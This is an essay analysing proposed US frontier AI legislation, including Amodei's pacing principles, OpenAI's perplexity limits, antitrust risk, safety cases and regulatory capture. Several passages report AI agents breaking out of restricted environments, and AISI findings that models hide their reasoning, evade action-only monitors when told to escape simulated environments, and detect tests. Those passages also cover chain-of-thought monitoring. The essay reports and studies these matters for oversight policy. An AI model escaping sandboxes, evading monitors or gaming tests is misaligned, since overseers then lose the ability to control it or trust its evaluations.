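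### Amodei's outline for a federal law

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei complained that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. He also wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Khan describes the testing regime in Anthropic's accompanying framework as modelled on the FAA. According to Quartz (2026), the framework would also tie civil penalties to a company's global revenue and increase them for repeated violations. Such penalties would deter a large company much more than California's $1 million maximum.

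In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes them at length. The last column below lists details that a regulator would probably need to revise often:

| Principle | What the law would do | Details that would need revision |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Require an assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, and public disclosure of serious incidents | What a good assessment contains |
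| Testing and auditing | Require tests by government agencies or organisations they license | The tests and pass marks |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has | Which systems and records this covers |
| Speed limit | Make developers wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones | The length of the wait and the meaning of "significantly" |
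| Pacing | Let the government block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security | The thresholds and the safeguards for each |

The speed limit is the clearest example of layering. It is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. It would impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could increase substantially. The outline does not mention a power to shorten the wait. If Congress left that power out of the law, the agency could respond quickly to new dangers, but Congress would have to pass another Act to shorten a wait that proved too long.

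Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports the waiting period but doubts it would be long enough. His group's model predicts that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty, and they rest on the generous assumptions that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Amodei's version would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

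Anthropic is trying a weaker version itself by waiting 14 days after it trains any model that advances the frontier. The company has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Lifland says the 14-day wait, if continued, would delay dangerous capabilities more than the six-week postponement, because Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining is on hold.

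The government's power under the outline is also weaker than an aviation regulator's. A new aircraft stays on the ground until the regulator approves it. Under Amodei's outline, the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, but the model might be released if the government did nothing. American drug law once had a similar weakness. According to *Certified Safe*, a 1938 Act gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to reject a new drug. In 1962, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required the FDA's positive approval. An AI agency with few staff would face the same problem if developers could proceed whenever officials ran out of time.

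Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power to block but expects disputes over judgements anyway, because the science of risk assessment is undeveloped. He would rather limit how much computing power developers may use for AI research. This would avoid many arguments about whether a particular model is safe, though officials would still have to decide what counts as AI research.

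Amodei, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), argues that companies should be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with the law. This liability is compatible with a presumption of compliance like the one EASA grants, which binds the authority but doesn't decide every claim by an injured passenger. Liability also gives developers a reason to go beyond an accepted method that they know is out of date.

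Amodei's position on state laws has shifted. In June, Anthropic wanted them to remain unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as its own proposal. By November, Amodei wanted any federal bill to mainly set a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. The November position is safer if the federal agency is slow or weak, but companies could face several different sets of rules.

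Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and could pass such a law. However, Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the White House may respond unfavorably.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) describes Amodei as asking the government to impose his own proposed regulations on every frontier company.

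The economic argument behind the charge is that an established developer could support costly rules because they would hurt smaller rivals more. If the required tests, assessments and evaluators cost $50 million a year, that is 0.5% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 10% for one that earns $500 million.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, answers that Anthropic has argued for regulation even when critics accused it of seeking regulatory capture. The plan's content is a better defence than this record, which is little evidence of whether the accusation is correct. The speed limit and the power to block models would mostly restrict the companies with the most capable models, including Anthropic. The plan also keeps companies liable for harm and lets states adopt stricter laws, and a company that only wanted protection would not normally request either.

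Capture could still occur later, when someone writes the tests and thresholds. An agency short of experts would probably rely on people from the leading developers, and small companies would have less influence on the details. A regulator can review such work critically, as the FAA did when it corrected industry standards for small aeroplanes, but the FAA had decades of experience with those aircraft.

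OpenAI's record is more open to criticism. Khan found that the company's June 2026 framework specified the pre-emption of state laws far more fully than the measurements, thresholds and assessors that the rest of the system needed. Companies would therefore have gained relief from state rules before most of the federal replacement existed. Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was a leading donor to Leading the Future, a political group that lobbies for policies friendly to the AI industry. In September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules based on capability and promised to keep supporting state legislation in the meantime (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

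### A limit measured by perplexity

On 30 November, Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a different kind of limit in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It would restrict how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. AI companies would agree on these limits and loosen them as safety methods improved. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one.

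OpenAI argues that shared rules are necessary so that cautious companies don't fall behind. In September, when an AI agent broke out of a restricted environment, the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits". That is too harsh for a first proposal, but Congress could not enforce the proposal in its current form.

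The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the passage has *N* tokens, then

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

A lower score is better. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one half, the score is ln 2, or about 0.69. Researchers also call this measure the pretraining loss when they apply it to a model that has finished only the first stage of training.

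In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues for using this score to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. He expects further major capabilities to appear between about 0.68 and 0.70. Developers would commit not to cross a common limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

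Perplexity has stayed useful as a measure while many benchmarks became obsolete, as Lorica (2026) acknowledges in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. It also accounts for more efficient training. A developer that learns to train an equally good model with half the computation might escape a computation threshold, but the model's perplexity score would be the same. For this reason, one comment quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* calls perplexity "directionally much better" than computation.

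Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game and push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

The first objection is that pretraining loss does not measure what a model gains after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems, write code and behave helpfully. Lorica gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. A limit based only on pretraining loss would have treated the two models the same.

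In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. Among openly available reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the frontier normally gained ten points a year, a cap would still allow about five. Ivanov doubts that the result carries over fully to the leading companies, which would put even more effort into later training if a cap left them no other way to improve.

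Comparing companies is also difficult because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-word passage equally well, so that the values of −ln *p*ᵢ add up to 910 for each:

| | Tokens in the passage | Log-perplexity per token | Below a limit of 0.68? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1,300 | 0.70 | No |
| Model B | 1,625 | 0.56 | Yes |

Model B would already have crossed the limit only because its developer splits words into smaller pieces. Davidmanheim (2026) reports in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to adjust for. They are right in principle, since dividing by the number of characters would give both models the same score. But if a statute set the limit at 0.68 per token, legislators would have to amend it before anyone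 could make that adjustment.

Gaming the test is harder to prevent. Models with lower scores face more restrictions, so a developer could deliberately make its model worse at predicting the kind of text in the official test while barely harming its useful abilities. An agency could respond by changing the text or keeping it secret. Davidmanheim still thinks perplexity is harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but agrees that a limit on pretraining alone would not be enough.

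A cap would also leave developers free to look for better training methods, which they could use to advance quickly once the limit rose.

Lawmakers have already had a similar experience with computation. Epoch AI, a research organisation, argues that computation has become a less reliable guide to capability because developers rely more on methods, such as synthetic data and later training, that existing laws often fail to count. In January 2025, Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that many governments were basing their laws on pretraining just as it might be "hitting a wall". By late 2026, however, curves from OpenAI and Anthropic showed that pretraining was still improving. A legislature in 2025 would therefore have been wrong to ignore either pretraining or later training.

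A law should treat perplexity as one possible means of compliance. The statute could prohibit developers from training models beyond the point where people can reliably monitor them, and require an agency to publish measurements and limits to implement this. The agency could then combine loss with tests of the finished model and replace either when it stopped working. Pachocki and Kaplan both seem to want something close to this, since neither proposes relying on perplexity alone.

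An agency under political or commercial pressure could quietly raise the limit. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring the agency to publish its evidence and take public comments before loosening a limit, while letting it tighten one immediately.

### Competitors who agree to slow down

Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits, which creates a problem under competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

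To prove an agreement, the subscribers have to show more than similar public statements, because the Supreme Court held in 2007 that parallel conduct alone does not establish one. Competitors may generally lobby the government together for a law, so Amodei's call for legislation is much safer legally than a private pact would be. Amodei had also asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

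Altman's reply is more convincing for some kinds of cooperation than for others. Companies can probably share research on how to monitor models without much legal risk, but a joint promise not to build models above a certain capability looks more like an agreement to restrict output. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

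Setting standards through a committee reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, once recruited 230 people to join a private standards association and vote against approving plastic conduit. The proposal failed by four votes, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to treat the campaign as protected lobbying. In 2004, Congress gave standards bodies such as ASTM some protection from antitrust damages, but it doesn't cover the companies that take part.

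These rules are a reason to divide the work as aviation does. If Congress or an agency sets the limit on capability, a company that obeys it is following the law and needs no agreement with its rivals. The companies can still help develop the tests, preferably through an open committee whose work the agency reviews.

This does not require a general exemption from antitrust law. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance could, for example, allow engineers from rival companies to compare methods of monitoring their models but not to discuss prices or release dates.

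## Objections to carrying the model over to frontier AI

Aviation's layers might not work as well if a legislature copied them into a frontier AI law. Aviation engineers know roughly how often most parts fail, and they learn what they got wrong from about 40 million flights a year. Their technology also changes slowly enough that a standard can take years to write and still be useful. Frontier AI developers have much less experience of accidents, and their technology leaves much less time to write a standard before it is out of date.

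### Can a regulator set a number?

The FAA can read "extremely improbable" as one in a billion per flight hour because engineers have failure rates to put into the calculation. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare the limits that a regulator could set for AI:

| Limit on | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 10²⁵ calculations in training | Easy to measure, even early in development | A very rough guide to danger |
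| Capability | The model can help a novice make a known weapon | Developers can test for it | Leaves out how many people would misuse the model and how well society is protected |
| Risk | The chance of a given amount of damage from cybercrime may rise by only so many percentage points | States the result the public cares about | Estimates are highly unreliable |

Only the limit on risk resembles aviation's objective. But Koessler and colleagues advise companies to use an acceptable level of risk to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds rather than let risk estimates alone decide a release. Companies now choose the acceptable level themselves, though Koessler and colleagues think regulators would be the most legitimate ones to choose it.

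An example shows why the estimates are a problem. Suppose criminals attempt ten attacks a year on water companies and 1% succeed, an average of one every ten years. The regulator allows a new model to add at most 0.25 successful attacks a year. Experts agree that the model would double the number of attempts to 20, but their estimates of the new success rate range from 1.5% to 4%. The model would then add between 0.2 and 0.7 successful attacks a year, which could be below or above the limit. A legislature could write this objective into law, but nobody could show convincingly that the model met it.

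*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to explain why aerospace methods transfer poorly to AI. Engineers can list most of the ways an aircraft might fail, but a general-purpose model is used in open-ended settings, and the harm also depends on what attackers and defenders do.

Modellers must also decide how the steps of an attack depend on one another. Suppose an attack has four steps, each with a 20% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all four is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. But if one skill decides all four, an attacker who passes the first step will pass the rest, so the chance is 20%, which is 125 times higher. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current models assume independence, although the evidence rarely justifies it. A model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be linked.

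Nuclear engineers faced a similar lack of accident data in the 1970s. In its Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission divided possible accidents into smaller failures, estimated the chance of each, and combined the estimates. Reviewers concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and the Commission withdrew its support for the summary in January 1979. Two months later, a stuck valve and operator mistakes led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The study had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk. Its overall figures were unreliable, but its analysis of how accidents happen was useful. A regulator could use AI risk models in the same way.

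Regulators also choose very different numbers even where they have data. A survey cited by Koessler and colleagues found that the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Uncertainty is therefore a good reason not to use a limit as a strict pass mark, but a weak reason for not setting one.

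Better methods may eventually allow that. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes thresholds based on measurable probabilities and connected to harms. It uses Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked probabilities that can represent dependent steps and the effect of defences, but many of the inputs still come from expert judgement.

A numerical limit also gives companies a reason to produce low risk estimates. Boeing's calculation for one MCAS malfunction, for example, came out exactly at the permitted figure. Koessler and colleagues suggest having a different expert assess each step, so that one estimates the chance of acquiring a dangerous virus and another the chance of releasing it. This makes it harder for anyone to adjust an estimate to reach the desired total. The regulator may still need to produce its own estimates, which takes considerable expertise.

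### Safety cases instead of a pass mark

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. British nuclear regulators have used safety cases since 1965. For a frontier model, the developer might argue that the model can't break into a well-defended network because it failed to do so in every realistic test, and that the tests drew out its full abilities. A regulator could challenge each claim separately. Unlike a single number, a safety case can also combine test results with evidence about safeguards and security.

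In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object to how AI researchers have borrowed the safety case from engineering. Engineers build a safety case from the start of development and update it until the system is retired. Most AI safety cases focus on release and rely heavily on developers having found no problems. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and crash-free test flights are only part of the evidence. A comparable case for an AI model would also have to explain the choice of training data and methods.

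Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case only confirms what its writers already believed. One example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. In 2009, an official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the contractor had left about 40% of the hazards open, and that the people preparing and checking the case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

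*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) adds that safety cases suit mature technology and can't rule out unknown risks, so they may create false confidence. That danger is greater if nobody outside the company examines the argument. In May 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that covered automated AI research and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size and the way it framed the questions.

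METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report, is more mixed. It agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. These reviews are good evidence that outsiders can find weaknesses in a developer's argument. But Anthropic chose to give METR access, and a regulator would need the power to demand it.

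Safety cases can support a layered law, but they don't replace accepted methods, which save work because many firms can use them. A safety case applies to only one system in one setting. Feakins and colleagues oppose turning good arguments into fixed standards because that would remove the flexibility that makes them useful. A regulator could avoid much of this conflict by accepting particular pieces of evidence in advance, such as a test protocol or a way of securing model weights. The developer would still have to explain why that evidence was sufficient for its own model.

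### Learning before the worst accident

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines. The FAA and NASA set up a confidential reporting system in 1976. NASA runs it, so pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the FAA, which could punish them. The FAA also generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days.

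Aviation also separates accident investigation from blame. Under international rules, investigators look for causes in order to prevent another accident, and they are independent of the authority that approved the aircraft. This independence let the NTSB and its foreign counterparts criticise the FAA's guidance after the 737 MAX crashes.

AI has only parts of this system. The EU's code and the American state laws require reports of serious incidents, but the public databases mostly depend on volunteers and use incompatible formats. According to Jackson and colleagues, selection effects also bias the data, since developers may publicise successes and leave out failures. Investigators often can't tell how much an AI system contributed to an attack, because the usual databases of software vulnerabilities don't record it.

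Some independent investigation has begun. METR published a brief investigation of how the agents behaved in the Hugging Face break-in. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests frontier models, investigated an incident that occurred during its own testing, according to its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Both organisations have the necessary expertise but lack the NTSB's legal power to obtain evidence.

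More reports would help with frequent, limited harms, such as models giving dangerous advice or leaking data, but much less with a catastrophe that nobody has yet seen. Suppose developers had kept ten frontier models in use for three years each without a catastrophe. From those 30 model-years, regulators could conclude with 95% confidence only that the yearly chance per model was below about 10% (3 ÷ 30). Even that holds only if all the models are equally dangerous, and newer ones are usually more capable.

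If the first major failure could kill thousands of people or be irreversible, regulators can't wait until it happens to learn what to fix. They need safety margins and limited releases from the start. The EU's code requires margins, but Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave them out of their safety frameworks. Aviation is a partial precedent, because regulators certify a new design before it carries passengers. But they can usually compare the design with earlier aircraft that have flown for millions of hours.

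The nuclear industry offers a way to learn from events that stop short of disaster. Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has analysed incidents at reactors to estimate how likely each was to lead to core damage, given what had already failed. It counts an incident as a "precursor" if that chance was at least one in a million. Someone investigating AI incidents could ask a similar question about the Hugging Face break-in by considering which safeguards remained and how likely they were to hold.

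The answer would depend heavily on judgement, but repeated analyses could show which safeguards failed most often. Developers would have to report failed safeguards even when nobody was hurt, but the states' definitions of a critical incident cover few such cases.

### Methods that expire quickly

Aviation regulators have no standard time for revising a method. The intervals depend on the subject and on who has to agree, as they do in other fields:

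| Method | Time | What the interval covers |
|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on planned changes to AI medical devices | 20 months | Draft in April 2023 to final version in December 2024 |
| ASTM's index of methods for small aeroplanes | About 20 months | Average between FAA acceptances |
| European technical standards | 6 years | Average development time |
| FDA guidance on cybersecurity in medical devices | 9 years | 2014 edition to its 2023 replacement |
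| Software standard for airliners | 19 years | DO-178B to DO-178C |
| FAA circular on system safety | 36 years | 1988 edition to its 2024 replacement |

Binding rules may take no longer than the slowest of these. The US Government Accountability Office examined 16 federal rules in 2009 and found that agencies took about four years on average to make them.

Even 20 months may be too slow for frontier AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. At that speed, a 20-month revision would span as much progress as Anthropic would have made in 40 months at its earlier pace.

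Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate of the pace of progress ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old speed, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, so the 20 months could correspond to anything from 22 to 58 months of earlier progress. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Results on well-defined tasks are also a weaker guide for regulators to messy real work. But METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

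Anthropic treats such a speed-up as a warning sign in its safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the change to AI. Cotra thought METR's evidence showed that the company had already crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

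Researchers can replace tests faster than most regulators can. In March 2025, METR released a set of tasks to measure the length of tasks AI models can complete. METR (2026) enlarged the set in January 2026 from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It needed more long tasks to keep up with the models, but had measured how long people took on only five of the 31. A drawback of frequent revision is that the newest tests are often the least thoroughly checked.

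Oversight methods can also become less reliable. Many developers monitor a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended investing in this method alongside others, but warned that it might be fragile. By December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had reported from AISI's testing that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

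AISI reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling, when asked, what their reasoning reveals. When AISI told recent models to escape from weak simulated test environments, they evaded a monitor more often if the monitor could see only their actions. Other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

Chain-of-thought monitoring will probably keep getting harder. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better text prediction to a stronger ability to reason without a visible chain of thought. It also finds that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give models more control over what they write. OpenAI expects monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent, yet describes it as a core pillar of its safety cases.

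A regulator that had accepted chain-of-thought monitoring as a means of compliance in July 2025 would have had good reason to reconsider within 17 months, which is sooner than the FAA usually accepts a new ASTM index. The method would still have had some value, so withdrawing it completely could have made developers less safe. Requiring a second safeguard would have been a better response.

A regulator could also make its acceptance conditional, for example by accepting monitoring only while the monitor catches a set share of misbehaviour planted by testers. The developer would have to measure this share for every major model and tell the regulator if it fell below the limit. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, based partly on 25 expert interviews, warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the relevant properties.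 Regular measurement could solve that problem, whereas a fixed revision date would not.

Officials can use AI to write and check tests faster too. But they still have to consult the public and decide how much risk to accept, and AI does little to shorten those steps.

### When the firms hold most of the expertise

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few firms with much to gain will organise to influence a rule, while each member of the public has too little at stake to resist. Stigler tested this on US state limits on truck weights in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks and where railways were less threatened by competition from trucks.

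For frontier AI, the theory predicts that leading developers will prefer methods that they already use and that smaller rivals will find costly. It also predicts weak public opposition. The theory explains less well why companies sometimes lose, or why the FAA rejected parts of standards that manufacturers had helped write.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test for capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Critics must show what the public interest required, that regulation moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended and caused the shift. Under this test, a compliance method isn't evidence of capture merely because engineers from AI companies drafted it. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, in which a regulation still does more good than harm, from strong capture, in which the public would be better off without it.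 Most worries about who writes compliance methods concern weak capture, which is a reason to repair the process rather than abandon it.

In the same book, the political scientist Nolan McCarty argues that when a subject is so complex that officials have to learn about it from the firms they regulate, policy tends to move towards what the firms want, even if the officials are honest. This fits frontier AI well. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic's invitation and interviewed about 15 employees, but Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could accelerate other developers. This may be a good reason, but readers can't judge for themselves.

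The most important remedy is technical staff in government who can recognise a weak argument. AISI shows that a government can recruit such people, and its December findings were inconvenient for the companies whose models it tests. But British law doesn't give AISI a general right to test models before release, so it relies on developers' cooperation, which may make it hesitant to publish its harshest conclusions.

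Governments can also pay for outsiders to take part. American insurance commissioners fund consumer representatives to attend their national meetings, and the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz found that such programmes can give consumers some influence over technical rules. The EU supports consumer groups and trade unions in a similar way, although companies still hold many of the seats on its AI standards committee. Funding lets outsiders attend and prepare but doesn't give them access to confidential test results, so they will have more influence over public questions, such as how much risk to accept.

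Outside evaluators need protection from the companies that hire them. Ziosi and colleagues list several proposals:

- developers could pay into a common fund for audits
- the regulator could choose auditors from a list and rotate them
- auditors could have a legal right to publish critical findings.

The first two would break the direct link between a favourable report and the next contract. They would work better than a rule like Illinois's, which bans only financial interests and still lets the developer select its auditor.

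Expiry dates help because a method that benefits an industry can otherwise survive through inertia. ASTM reviews its standards every five years and withdraws any that its members haven't renewed by the end of the eighth year. A year or 18 months might suit frontier AI better. The drawback is that a method's acceptance could expire before the regulator approves a replacement. Developers could then lose the presumption of compliance but still propose the old method with fresh evidence. The inconvenience would encourage revision without forcing anyone to stop work.

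Published reasons make biased decisions easier to challenge. The FAA's 2026 decisions on Part 23 standards show which parts it accepted and which it changed, so a competitor or safety group can see where to object. METR offers a useful model for handling confidential evidence. It negotiated the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

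### When optional guidance becomes compulsory

American courts have described how guidance can in effect become law. In 1992 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required factories and power stations to do enough periodic monitoring of their emissions to produce reliable data. In guidance issued six years later, it told state officials to review the existing monitoring and demand more where it was inadequate. The EPA stated at the end that the document was intended only as guidance.

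Power companies and other industries sued. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), a federal appeals court set aside the EPA's whole guidance document because the agency had in effect written a new rule without taking public comments. The judges looked at how officials would use the document and gave little weight to its standard disclaimer. They considered guidance binding in practice if an agency treats it as controlling, bases enforcement on it, or leads firms to believe that the agency will reject their permits unless they follow the guidance.

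Pressure to comply doesn't by itself make guidance binding, however. In *National Mining Association v. McCarthy* (2014), the same court allowed EPA guidance on water pollution from coal mines. Companies might feel obliged to follow the guidance, but it imposed no legal duty, and they could later challenge an actual permit decision. An AI agency could therefore publish recommended tests without a full rulemaking if its staff really considered alternatives.

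Even when guidance is optional, companies can find it hard to use another method. The legal scholar Nicholas Parrillo interviewed 135 people in agencies, companies and other organisations for a study published in 2019. He found that companies felt the most pressure to follow guidance when they needed an official's approval before they could act, or dealt with the same agency repeatedly. Officials often resisted alternatives because they wanted to treat companies consistently and had little time to examine each request. A frontier AI law that required approval before release would create all these conditions, since a few developers would need approval from the same small office several times a year.

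Congress could reduce the problem by writing a presumption of compliance into the statute, as European aviation law does. Congress would then have openly chosen the legal effect of the published method. The agency would also need a deadline for deciding on alternative methods, or a developer in a hurry would use the published method even if it had a better one of its own.

Removing detailed methods would not solve the problem either. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), Cary Coglianese argues that the case for rules based on results has been largely theoretical, and that such rules work only if regulators can specify and measure the right result. After New Zealand adopted a performance-based building code in the early 1990s, builders used new cladding systems that officials had approved with too little evidence, and many houses leaked and rotted. A 2009 estimate commissioned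 by the government put the number of affected homes at about 42,000 and the cost at NZ$11.3 billion.

Passing a test can also replace meeting the objective that the test was supposed to measure. Volkswagen programmed about 11 million diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. AISI notes that frontier models are increasingly able to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. Volkswagen's engineers intended to deceive the regulator, but an AI developer could pass a test this way without knowing it. If the agency had made that test the only accepted way to show compliance, the developer would have fully followed the guidance, and officials would have little reason to look further.
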